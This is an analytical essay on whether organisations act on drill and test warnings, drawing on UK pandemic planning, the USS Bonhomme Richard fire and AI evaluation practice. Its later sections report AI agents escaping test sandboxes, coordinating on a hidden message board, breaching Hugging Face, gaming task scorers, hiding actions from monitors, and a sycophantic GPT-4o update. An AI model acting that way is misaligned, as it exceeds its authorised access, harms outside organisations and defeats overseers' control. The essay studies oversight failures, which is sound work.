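A chief executive can order a repair, pay for it and move staff to it the same day, which the British readiness board could not do. But unlike Hunt and Lidington, he may gain by deciding that a worrying test result is not serious enough to delay a launch. Giving a second person the power to block the launch would reduce this risk, provided the chief executive could not easily replace that person.

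The frameworks usually set deadlines by events instead of dates. In OpenAI's 2025 version, a model with "High" capability in a listed area, such as helping with cyberattacks, needed adequate safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability also needed them during development. A launch works well as a deadline because the company wants to release the model and can't do so until the safeguards are adequate. It works less well for faults that testers discover after the launch, because fixing them could mean withdrawing or restricting a product that people already use. A calendar date would be more useful for those faults.

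Findings outside the listed capabilities can end up with no owner. Suppose testers find that a model often claims to have finished tasks when it has not. This does not help anyone build a weapon or break into a network, so it may cross no threshold, however often it happens. OpenAI's 2025 framework listed some worrying behaviours for further research, including deliberately doing badly on tests and undermining safeguards. But it set no thresholds at which these behaviours would require safeguards, although it did so for cyberattacks.

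An ordinary product team may well fix such a fault, since customers dislike software that misreports its work. But if the repair is expensive or would delay a launch, nobody has a duty under the framework to insist on it. Similarly, the three issues that dropped out of the Cygnus work plan had been noticed and thought important, but they were not part of anyone's project.

A developer could close this gap by giving every serious finding a named owner and a deadline, whether or not it crosses a threshold. The owner could fix the fault or decide to accept it, as the UK guidance on lessons allows, if she recorded her reasons. The rule would add work, because testers produce many findings and somebody would have to sort the serious ones from the trivial. That person would need some independence from the team planning the launch.

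### Evaluators who can report but not order

Outside evaluators are in much the same position as the team that ran Cygnus. Apollo Research can tell a developer that its model breaks rules in tests, but it cannot make the developer retrain the model. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the government, but it tests models by agreement with the companies and has no legal power to stop a release.

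There are good reasons to separate testing from repair. An evaluator may understand a model's faults well but know little about what a repair would break elsewhere. Evaluators who ordered a repair might also be reluctant to report that it had failed.

The arrangement depends on someone else being required to respond, as US nuclear sites are when assessors find a weakness. An AI developer may have no such obligation when an outside evaluator finds a problem with its model. The evaluator can publish its findings and hope that customers or journalists will put pressure on the developer, but it may be unable to publish if its contract requires the developer's consent.

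## When does a drill become a ritual?

A drill is a ritual when no possible result would change what people do next. Suppose the city in the flood example phones the senior official's deputies every month to check that they can approve a warning, and one deputy doesn't answer. The drill is a working test if the city then gives that deputy a new phone or more training. But if a clerk just writes "no reply" in a log and phones again a month later, the city learns nothing it will use.

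A drill can go well for years without becoming a ritual, as long as the organisation would act on a bad result. If a deputy answers drill calls promptly for ten years, the calls are still worth making if the city would act the first time she didn't. Outsiders can't observe what an organisation would have done, but they can compare what it did after failed drills with what it did after successful ones. If there is no difference, the drill is probably a ritual. Organisers can also check in advance whether a bad result would lead to action by writing down who will do what if the drill goes badly.

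### How drills lose their purpose

Most organisations want drills to prepare their staff for an emergency, but readiness is hard to measure, so they set a target such as one drill every 60 days and count the drills. A busy manager can meet that target with a shorter and easier drill. Attendance is also easy to count, and a full list of names can be accepted in place of evidence that anyone did the task well.

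Repeated failure then starts to look normal, and people may stop worrying about bad results if no emergency follows. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers came to accept damage to the seals on the space shuttle's boosters because earlier flights had returned safely. In 1986, a seal failure destroyed Challenger.

### The fire drills on the USS Bonhomme Richard

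The USS Bonhomme Richard, an American amphibious assault ship, had been in maintenance for 19 months when it caught fire at its pier in San Diego on 12 July 2020. The fire burned for more than four days and did over $3 billion in damage, and the Navy scrapped the ship. Investigators blamed arson, but the sailor the Navy charged was acquitted in 2022, according to a commentary by a former frigate commander for the U.S. Naval Institute. His lawyers had argued that faulty vehicles or batteries might have started the fire, but the crew needed to be able to put it out whatever the cause.

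The U.S. Navy's *Command Investigation into the Facts and Circumstances Surrounding the Fire* (2021), led by Vice Admiral Scott Conn, found that the crew had failed 14 times in a row to get water or foam onto the base of a fire within the time standard, and that few of the crew took part in training.

The ship had eight emergency teams for fires in port, and each had to drill every 60 days, for a total of 48 drills a year. The crew recorded 37 in the year before the fire. But the Navy's tracking software listed only three duty sections for the ship, which would need just 18 drills, so 37 could have looked like more than enough. The report on a 2018 fire aboard another ship, the USS Oscar Austin, had already warned that the software allowed this.

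Course records looked even better, with 119 people having taken a course in damage control when the ship needed only 100. Yet the ship's teams failed 16 of the 37 drills. The second-in-command was supposed to lead the training team responsible for running and grading drills, but he attended none of its seven training sessions after he came aboard in November 2019.

Between 28 December 2019 and 22 February 2020, the emergency teams failed 11 drills in a row, and investigators found no record that anyone scheduled extra drills in response. The software marked a team red until the team passed a drill. Two of the teams had been red for 106 days when they passed in April.

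The captain and his deputy told investigators they had not known about the 11 failures. But the chief engineer said written critiques of the drills went directly to them, and the officer in charge of damage control said he had raised concerns with them and the chief engineer. These accounts are hard to reconcile, but either way, the drill results had no recorded effect for weeks.

Three teams did pass drills in April and again in June, which suggests that somebody cared about the red marks. But the drill plan did not require sailors to put on breathing apparatus or firefighting suits, and several sailors said they rehearsed each drill beforehand in the same spot. The pandemic explains part of this, since the fleet had suggested walk-through drills in April 2020 to keep sailors apart. However, investigators found that the crew's drills had mostly been walk-throughs before the pandemic too.

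The June score sheets also show full marks for attacking the fire within 12 minutes, which is hard to reconcile with 14 consecutive failures. Perhaps the investigators did not count a walk-through as meeting the standard. The case against the drills does not depend on the figure of 14, because the 11 failures have dates and scores.

The ship also had to hold larger drills with firefighters from ashore, at set points in the maintenance period.

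| Drill | Due | Held | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | December 2018 | January 2019 | Satisfactory, although the crew took 14 minutes to attack the fire |
| Second | May 2019 | July 2019 | 95.83%, although the crew took 16 minutes, or 23 by the timeline in the same report |
| Third | November 2019 | Never | None |

The ship's fire safety council, a committee of ship and maintenance staff, postponed the third drill until February 2020, partly because the earlier ones had been successful. It later postponed the drill again, to April, also citing past scores, and then the pandemic intervened. The second drill's report had listed response time as needing improvement, but the score of 95.83% was easier to quote. If a drill's result can only be used to justify skipping further drills, that is arguably worse than everybody ignoring it.

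For a year, the crew's drill plans had placed the fire in one of three sleeping areas, but the real fire started in a vehicle storage area. At least ten minutes passed between the first sign of smoke and the alarm. The crew had not practised with the ship's firefighting foam for over a year, and nobody turned it on, though the investigators thought it could have slowed the fire. Nobody got water or foam onto the base of the fire that day.

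Better drills might not have saved the ship, because its hold was full of flammable material and 187 of its 216 fire stations were officially out of use. But a realistic drill in the storage area would probably have exposed some of these problems. When sailors went to the nearest fire stations on the day of the fire, they found hoses missing or cut, which a walk-through can miss because nobody has to use a hose.

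### Rules written after the USS Miami

The Navy had lost the submarine USS Miami in similar circumstances eight years earlier. A shipyard worker set fire to it during maintenance in Maine in May 2012, causing more than $700 million in damage. The Navy responded in 2014 with a fire safety manual for ships under repair, known as the 8010 Manual, which required the larger drills and the fire safety councils.

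The Bonhomme Richard's captain told investigators that he had not read the whole fire safety manual and mainly knew the chapter on drills. His deputy had received no training on it. The fire safety council, set up under the manual to keep ships safe, approved each delay to the drills.

Conn concluded that the Navy had identified the right lessons in 2012, after the fire aboard the Miami. He attributed the similarities between that fire and the one aboard the Bonhomme Richard to "failing to rigorously implement the policy changes designed to preclude recurrence" (quoted in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Bonhomme Richard Fire*, 2021). The lessons had therefore changed Navy policy, but the changes did not reach the Bonhomme Richard's crew.

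The manual itself may also have been at fault. An admiral who endorsed the investigation noted that its writers produced it quickly, with submarines and the Navy's own shipyards in mind, and extended it to surface ships only later. A crew in a private shipyard may have found parts of it hard to apply. But this does not excuse the postponed drills, which the ship could have held.

The problem went well beyond one crew. The U.S. Navy's *Major Fires Review* (2021) examined 15 fires and fire safety failures between 2008 and 2020 and found an "entrenched checklist mentality" in several of them. Crews met the written requirements and assumed this would protect them. Several ships relied on occasional inspections by outsiders to prove they were ready, and their crews' skills declined between inspections. The review also found that one fire was the third major fire in 30 years in the same space on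 the same class of cruiser, and that the fleet had not carried out two important recommendations from an earlier investigation.

### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Navy's progress twice. GAO's *Navy Ship Fires* (2023) found that the Navy had lost lessons from fires over time because it had no consistent process for collecting and sharing them. Some commands used the official database of lessons, while others relied on email or meetings.

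The Navy also knew little about its smaller fires. One of its studies found that about 92% of the fires in port in 2017 and 2018 were missing from the official reporting system. This may be partly because reporting was tedious. Staff said a single report in the newer system could take two to four hours.

GAO found that individual Navy schools and commands evaluated their own courses and drills, but the Navy had no overall goals or measures to show whether the training as a whole was making fires rarer or less severe. Even a complete failure of the training programme might therefore have gone unnoticed until a ship burned.

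By the time of GAO's *Navy Ship Maintenance* (2025), the Navy had gone more than five years without a major fire on a ship under repair. GAO credited this partly to better fire safety and a better safety culture. Luck is an unlikely explanation. The Navy had 13 such fires between May 2008 and July 2020, roughly one a year. If fires had kept breaking out at random at that rate, the chance of having none for the next five years and five months would have been about 0.3%, assuming the Navy did a similar amount of repair work in both periods.

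It is less clear which reform helped, but a likely candidate is the surprise inspections that the Navy started soon after the fire. Conn's investigation reports that inspectors had visited 17 ships by late October 2020 and found sailors who did not know they were on an emergency team. By late November they had visited 26 ships and seen substantial improvement. Surprise inspections are hard to turn into a ritual because crews can't rehearse them and inspectors can require the ship to fix what they find. In 2021 the Navy also set up a senior board to check whether its reforms stayed in force and worked.

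The Navy's warnings to repair contractors were less effective. The Navy can formally request that a contractor correct a safety fault, but the request carries no fine. It issued a severe warning of this kind before the Bonhomme Richard fire, and the safety problems continued. The Maritime Executive's *GAO* (2025) adds that a few contractors have received 100 or more citations during a single maintenance period with no apparent consequences. Five of the six ship crews GAO interviewed said that citations had little or no lasting effect on contractors. These citations are also close to a ritual by the test for a ritual drill, because the hundredth citation leads to the same response as the first.

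A staff shortage also puts the improvement at risk. The Maritime Executive reported that 39 fire safety officers were doing work that required 67, with gaps at night and on weekends. Most major fires occur at those times, and the Bonhomme Richard caught fire on a Sunday.

### Fantasy documents

Plans and reports can become rituals as well. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke coined the term "fantasy documents" for plans that organisations make for disasters they have little prospect of controlling. His examples include plans for cleaning up a huge oil spill on open water and for protecting civilians in a nuclear war. Nobody had enough experience of such events to know what would work, so the planners compared them to something more familiar. Clarke argued that the plans worked mainly as symbols, because they persuaded the public, and often the organisation itself, that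 the danger was under control. He did not think the planners were necessarily lying.

Thomas Birkland, a political scientist, extended the idea to reports written after a disaster. In *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (2009) he argued that many of them are written to prove that someone in authority has done something, and that people generally ignore them once they are published. It is hard to test whether an organisation has learned from a rare event, so nobody may ever notice that a report is poor. Hallett similarly complained that British exercise reports had become an end in themselves.

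Birkland's article offers a theory of why this happens but doesn't count how often it does. One weakness of the theory is that a reader can call any report a fantasy document if nothing changes afterwards, even if the report was good. The 8010 Manual, for example, dealt with real causes of the Miami fire, and its drills could have prepared the Bonhomme Richard's crew. It failed on that ship because it wasn't followed. By contrast, an oil company that followed its plan exactly might still be unable to clean up the spill.

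An exercise can show whether the plan is faulty or the crew failed to follow it, provided that the exercise is allowed to fail. If a crew follows the plan and the simulated fire still spreads, the plan is at fault. An exercise in which the crew ignores the plan tests the crew and provides little evidence about the plan.

### Why a dull drill can still work

Defenders of routine drills reasonably argue that a drill can be practice as well as a test, and that practice may be useful even if nobody looks at the result. A sailor who has put on breathing apparatus a hundred times can do it in the dark while frightened. The hundredth time is bound to be boring, and her officers may learn nothing new from it.

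Research on memory partly supports this. *Effect of Overlearning on Retention* (1992), by James Driskell and two colleagues, pooled earlier experiments and found that people remember a task better if they keep practising after they can do it, but that the benefit fades within weeks. Both results are reasons to hold drills often, even when they are dull.

The best-known example comes from the World Trade Center, where Rick Rescorla, head of security for the bank Morgan Stanley, made its employees practise walking down the stairs. *The Unthinkable* (Amanda Ripley, 2008) describes how he held surprise drills and timed the employees. On 11 September 2001, nearly all of the roughly 2,700 employees in the south tower escaped, though Rescorla did not. The drills probably helped, but the bank's offices were below the floors the plane hit, so many of them might have survived without the drills.

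The test for a ritual therefore has to allow for practice, because a drill whose results nobody uses can still be worthwhile if it makes people better at the task. Measuring them again later, without warning, shows whether it did. But people have to practise the task itself. Rescorla's employees walked down the stairs, whereas the Bonhomme Richard's sailors often only talked through what they would do. As a result, the sailors gained little skill and their officers learned little about what they could do.

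High turnover strengthens the case for routine drills. The former frigate commander points out that new sailors replace experienced ones during a long maintenance period. A drill that bores a veteran may be the first a new sailor has done.

### Tests before an AI model's release

The defence of dull drills mostly doesn't apply to AI evaluations. A model normally learns nothing from being tested, since its developer does not train it on the test, so an evaluation is worth running mainly for its results. The people who run it may gain some practice, and a series of scores can show how fast models are improving, which helps a developer plan its safeguards. But if no score could affect the model's release or those plans, the evaluation is a ritual.

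Some safety test results have changed how a model was released. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models because, after testing, it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon, though it had not established that the model would. Less worrying results would have led to a release without the extra safeguards, so these tests were not a ritual. Test results have occasionally stopped a release altogether.

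An evaluation can also stop being informative when models reach the top of its scale. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledged that the model had done so on most of the company's automated tests of the ability to do AI research. The tests could no longer help rule out a higher level of risk, and the company relied largely on a survey of its own staff instead. Anthropic was right to disclose this. If a developer kept running such tests and listing the scores in its system card, the scores would add no evidence.

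Tests that every model fails can still be worth repeating, for the same reason that people keep smoke alarms that have never gone off. One example is a test of whether a model can copy itself to another computer and keep running there. Such a test becomes a ritual only if a success would change nothing. The developer can guard against that by stating beforehand what it will do if a model succeeds.

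Outsiders would find it hard to apply this test to a whole system card, because a card usually gives the scores but seldom lists, for each evaluation, the score that would have delayed the launch. Developers could add this with one more column in a table. Readers could then see which evaluations had no limit listed and, over several releases, whether the developer had moved a limit just as a model was about to cross it.

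### Is red teaming security theatre?

"Security theatre" means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. Michael Feffer and colleagues applied the term to AI in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), which compared published research with cases from industry. They found little agreement on what red teaming was for, who should do it, or what a developer should do with the results. They accepted that companies might be using it well in private, but thought companies and governments came close to theatre when they presented such a loosely defined activity as an answer to every risk. They proposed questions for red teams to answer before, during and after their work.

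The paper covers red teaming in 2023 and early 2024. It could not show how much of that work was theatre, because companies published so little about what they did with the findings. But its question about decisions is much the same as the test for a ritual drill. Even if a red team does its job and finds 50 ways to misuse a model, the exercise is theatre if the launch would go ahead unchanged whatever the team found.

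*Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, describes repeated cycles in which one group attacks a model, another repairs it, and the first attacks again. Engineers in such a cycle use the findings to decide what to do next, so it is not a ritual. The team also warns that nobody can finish making an AI system secure, and that red teaming is no substitute for systematic measurement. The paper is Microsoft's account of its own work, and outsiders can't check how many of the 100 products went through the full cycle.

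### OpenAI's safety drills

Evaluations test the model, but a developer's staff also have to respond to bad results, and they can practise doing so. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for safety drills, recommending at least one a year, to prepare for fast-moving emergencies. OpenAI said at the time that the drills would test its procedures against the pressures of its business and its own culture.

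That was an unusually good aim for a drill, because commercial pressure would make a real warning hard to act on. The revised framework of April 2025 appears to have dropped the commitment. OpenAI may still run such drills, but outsiders no longer have a public commitment to hold it to.

A useful drill would be simple to run. A week before a planned launch, the company could give its safety staff a realistic but fake test result showing that the model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Only one or two senior people would know it was fake. The organisers would time how long the news took to reach someone who could stop the launch, and record whether that person did. They would have to end the drill before it caused a real delay, and they could not repeat it often, because staff would start to doubt genuine warnings.

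Such a drill could also become a ritual. If the warning took four days to reach the chief executive one year and four days again the next, the company would have held its yearly drill on time but would be no better prepared.

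## Did AI developers act on the warnings their own tests gave?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that can carry out a long series of actions on a computer by itself. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble three times in the seven weeks before the breach.

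This was a real incident, not a drill for OpenAI's staff. But the warnings came from the company's own training and testing, so, as with findings from an exercise, someone had to record each one, tell a person who could act on it, and check that the fix worked.

### Three warnings before the breach

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what an agent can reach. Many of these sandboxes should have had no connection to the internet or to other agents. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI traces the failure of that isolation to the spring. On 8 May, an agent in training received a task it could not complete without files from the internet. It tried and failed to get out through an internal service that supplied software to the sandboxes. Within a week, other agents were leaving notes for one another on that service, and by 26 May some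 had used the service to get online.

Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed that agents were on the internet without permission. The report does not name the team or explain whom the team told.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, an evaluation in which models try to find and exploit weaknesses in software. They saw the agents using the message board and moving through the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The day before, agents had gained an administrator's powers over the software service, but responders discovered this only in July.

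The last warning was the most obvious. Heavy agent activity crashed the service late on 4 July, and responders found signs of the takeover the next day. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the routes it knew about, rebuilt the service and reported the flaw to its maker. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July and had a new message board by the end of that day. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

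| Warning | Who received it | What they did | Where the chain broke | Time before the breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May: message board and forbidden internet access | An internal team | Nothing that OpenAI reports | Step 3: the finding did not reach the people who could act | About 46 days |
| 27 June: alert about the research network | On-call response staff | Investigated, then advised letting the run continue | Probably step 5: nobody made a change | 14 days |
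| 4–5 July: crash and signs of a takeover | Incident responders and their leaders | Rebuilt the service and resumed testing | Step 6: no retest showed that the repair worked | 6 days |

It is unclear at which step the response to the June warning failed. If the on-call staff could stop the run themselves, they received the warning and decided not to act on it. If they could only advise, the warning may never have reached anyone who could stop the run.

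It is also odd that the June finding did not reach the leaders handling the July outage. Two groups of staff had seen the message board, including the responders of 27 June, but OpenAI says that these leaders were unaware of it eight days later. Rebuilding the service happened to wipe the board, but leaders who did not know about it had no reason to check whether agents could make another.

OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, but its timeline lists no retest between the rebuild and the restart. The timeline lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July, without identifying who made them. If staff noticed that these attempts had failed, they may have been reassured.

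OpenAI then took another week to learn what its agents had done. Hugging Face caught the intrusion through its own monitoring, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its own systems, and about five and a half hours later responders began stopping the evaluation. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face recognised them. On 21 July OpenAI announced that it was responsible.

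The alert that led to this discovery was about a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. If the agents had stopped after 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to link them to Hugging Face.

### Why testing went on

OpenAI's report gives no reason for the advice of 27 June. One plausible reason is that ExploitGym requires models to hack, so an alert about hacking could look like a sign that the evaluation was working. The advice is also hard to judge without knowing how many false alarms the staff dealt with. Letting the run continue would have been an understandable mistake if the tool had raised 50 similar alerts that month and 49 were harmless, but much harder to defend if it had raised only two.

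The staff may also have lacked a rule to apply. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary that accompanied the technical report, lists planned improvements to the company's incident response, including clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. These plans suggest that not everyone knew these things in June.

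The company already had a response plan for AI safety incidents, but it acknowledges that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into either safety or security. A security engineer might see an intruder in the network and close the route it had used. A researcher who studies whether models follow instructions might worry more that agents working on separate tasks had started to cooperate. The security team rebuilt the service in early July, but the people in charge did not recognise the wider significance of the message board.

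Impossible tasks were part of the problem. ExploitGym's creators had suggested that some of its tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898, or 22%. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The first escape attempt, on 8 May, had also started with an impossible task. If someone had followed up the May finding properly, they could have removed such tasks or given agents a safe way to give up, as well as closing a hole in the network.

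Leaving the fault unfixed probably made matters worse, because a model can learn from a fault in its training environment. The unreleased model that led the attack had trained while agents could use the message board and get online. OpenAI reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the environment had become more common, and that training had sometimes rewarded them. OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to the attack, though it has not shown how much.

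OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Before July, the company used such monitoring on many training runs but not on these evaluations. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. A monitor should do well on a case its designers already know. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and on 27 June nobody stopped the run.

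### How much of the record is independent?

OpenAI asked two outside groups to examine the agents' behaviour: METR, which tests what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the main message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

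OpenAI's technical report describes agents looking online for solutions to their tasks, but METR's investigators found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would reject answers obtained this way.

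But the investigation does little to establish who ignored what. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the events of May, and nearly all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary with the same title that they did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned fixes. Everything known about what staff saw in May, and about the advice of 27 June, comes from OpenAI.

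METR disclosed that three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and that the company could redact information that was not already public. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in had affected some judgement calls in the drafting, though it stood by its conclusions.

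OpenAI's account deserves some trust because much of it is damaging to OpenAI. It includes the advice to let the run continue, which a company that wanted to look good would have left out. Even so, OpenAI chose its words carefully. The technical report describes a missed opportunity, concluding that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The summary published the same day uses "should" instead of "could", which comes closer to admitting a mistake.

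California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* says the suit alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of escaping agents. Ignoring the signs would be a very different failure from missing them, because OpenAI would have had to notice them first. The attorney general alleges at least 80 incidents and accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with public material. OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly and that every major AI lab had found the same problem. No court has tested the allegations, though one may eventually see more evidence.

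European law obliges developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but this may not provide any more information about the attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duty starts when a model goes on the market, and the model that led the attack never did.

### The GPT-4o update that felt wrong

OpenAI had overruled a warning from its own testers a year earlier, with less serious results. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made the model more sycophantic, or inclined to tell people what they want to hear. It flattered users, agreed with them too readily, and encouraged some of their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing the update three days later and explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*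 (May 2025).

Before the release, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But its scores on automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' concerns and later admitted that this was the wrong choice.

This warning reached the people who could act, so it got further than the one in May 2026. It was weak partly because its wording, "slightly off", didn't identify a fault that anyone could repair. A developer also can't stop every launch that makes a tester uneasy. But the trial was a poor reason to dismiss the testers. People tend to like flattery, so the fault itself may have improved the score that OpenAI relied on. The committee that postponed the Bonhomme Richard's fire drill had also trusted a good score over a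 written criticism.

OpenAI said afterwards that behaviour problems could block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement rather than a number. That was a sensible fix, because decision-makers would give more weight to the next warning of this kind.

### Could the developers have warned each other?

Tests by developers other than OpenAI also reached the outside world. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* reports that Anthropic identified three incidents in which its Claude models got onto the internet during cyber evaluations and entered real organisations' systems. Meta has said that its models hacked real systems in tests too, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Mint's *OpenAI resumes AI model training offline after series of breakout events* names Google's Gemini as another model whose tests reached the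 outside world.

The cases had different causes. OpenAI's agents broke through barriers to reach Hugging Face. In some of the other cases, people had left a route to the internet open by mistake while telling the model that it was working in a simulation. A model told this may attack a real company as if it were part of the exercise. Checking the connection before the test would address that problem more directly than retraining the model.

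Mint describes the incidents with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as happening during evaluations by third parties. The developers may have shared a testing contractor, or each may have used a different one. A shared contractor could have protected all its clients by correcting its set-up once. If the contractors were separate, each developer would have needed to hear about the fault from a competitor or from the news.

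Anthropic disclosed its three incidents on 30 July, and the tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Other developers could not have learned from the announcement before the Hugging Face breach, which had happened more than two weeks earlier. A private warning might have reached them before the breach, but only if Anthropic had already noticed the incidents.

Anthropic made its disclosure nine days after OpenAI's, and Meta made its own within weeks. OpenAI's announcement may have prompted both companies to search their own records, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. If the announcement did prompt them, they responded quickly by the standards of the exercises in earlier sections.

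The developers also had a more general warning, though it may have come too late to help in July. The Decoder reported soon after OpenAI's disclosure that METR had recently documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. But an instruction to confirm that the test machine can't reach the internet would be more useful than a general warning to an engineer setting up a cyber evaluation.

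### Pauses and a shelved release

Developers did act on some of their findings, and accepted considerable delays to do so. After discovering the breach, OpenAI shut down its work on the model that had led the attack. It then paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also moved staff to security and safety work. After a second escape in September, it again stopped training its most capable models.

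Anthropic took similar steps. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Stopping the evaluations removed the immediate danger to outsiders but also meant learning less about what the models could do, which may be acceptable for a few weeks but not for a year.

These pauses are strong evidence that developers do not always carry on regardless of what their tests show. Britain's pandemic readiness board spent years on lessons it lacked the staff to act on, while OpenAI reassigned engineers within weeks. But the pauses are better evidence that developers respond to incidents than that they respond to warnings, because most followed real break-ins, and state officials and journalists were asking questions by the time OpenAI announced its first pause.

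The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence on that point. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped plans to release the model in October because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If the report is right, a test result stopped the launch. The fault was also of the behavioural kind that OpenAI had promised to take more seriously after GPT-4o. The company had other reasons for caution that month, including its second escape, so the test result may not have been the only cause.

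The companies have probably heeded other warnings that nobody outside them knows about. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has observed where models cheat to earn rewards. Outsiders can't check this claim because OpenAI gives no numbers. Still, it would be wrong to assume the three missed warnings were typical.

### Did the repairs hold?

The repairs OpenAI made after July did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, a model in training found a configuration error, got online and contacted an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. Most accounts agree on the date, but *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* (Singh) gives 2 September.

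Detection had become much faster. In July, agents were online for more than 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. In September, monitoring flagged the problem within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours.

By the time of the September run, OpenAI had fixed its failure to notice problems but not yet its failure to stop them. Under rules it had announced in August, staff who received a severe alert were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The company had also said it was still building tools to shut down evaluations when nobody responded. The September run continued well past the 30 minutes.

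The route to the internet was different in September, so an engineer could have truthfully marked July's finding as fixed and still been surprised. But the more important lesson from July was that a capable model could get out by a route nobody had thought of, and in that broader sense the fault had come back. The harm was much smaller in September, partly because detection was faster.

OpenAI had already red-teamed its research systems during the August pause. It then did a more demanding retest, using large numbers of its own agents to look for ways out. After July, it had kept connections to a few services for purposes such as logging and authentication. The agents found weaknesses in "almost every one of these services" that gave them limited internet access, according to a company statement quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security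 risks*.

This result was alarming, but it is what a good test should produce, since OpenAI found the holes before its models used them in training. The company patched them and told the suppliers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, says the company also built an offline setting for training, restarted training there on 1 October, and intends to keep internet access off until it considers its safeguards adequate. Removing the connection is a more reliable fix than guarding it, because staff don't have to predict every route a model could use.

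Outsiders have confirmed little of this. METR and Redwood said on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the patches.

In November OpenAI announced a programme giving METR, Apollo Research and two other groups more access to its systems. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons. OpenAI also said that month that it now monitored every internal use of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

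It is too early to say whether the latest repairs will last. Agents got online on 8 July and again on 20 September, 74 days later. OpenAI's November statement came only 48 days after training restarted, so even a perfect record over that period would be weak evidence that the repairs will hold. The company has also kept finding incidents in its old records, and by late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some escapes may be discovered long after they happen, as the Medicare breach was.

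### Which of the four mechanisms fit?

The lack of an owner is the best-supported explanation. The team that had the May finding either did not pass it on or passed it to someone who did not act. OpenAI plans to define who owns the response to such incidents and who may stop a run, which comes close to admitting that this had been unclear. The company's framework settled who would decide about a release, but these warnings arose during training and testing.

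Warning senior people may not have been enough. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați*, which relays a Reuters report, cites five people familiar with the matter who said security concerns had reached OpenAI's executives and board. These included overly wide access to internal documents and weak checks on software tools. The sources were anonymous and mostly worried about leaks, so their accounts are not evidence that the directors knew about the message board.

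Scripting explains little, because the tests repeatedly exposed the weakness. OpenAI's defences do seem to have rested on the assumption that separate agents would not cooperate, which resembles a gap in an exercise scenario. But once agents began cooperating, staff saw it happen and no longer had to imagine the possibility.

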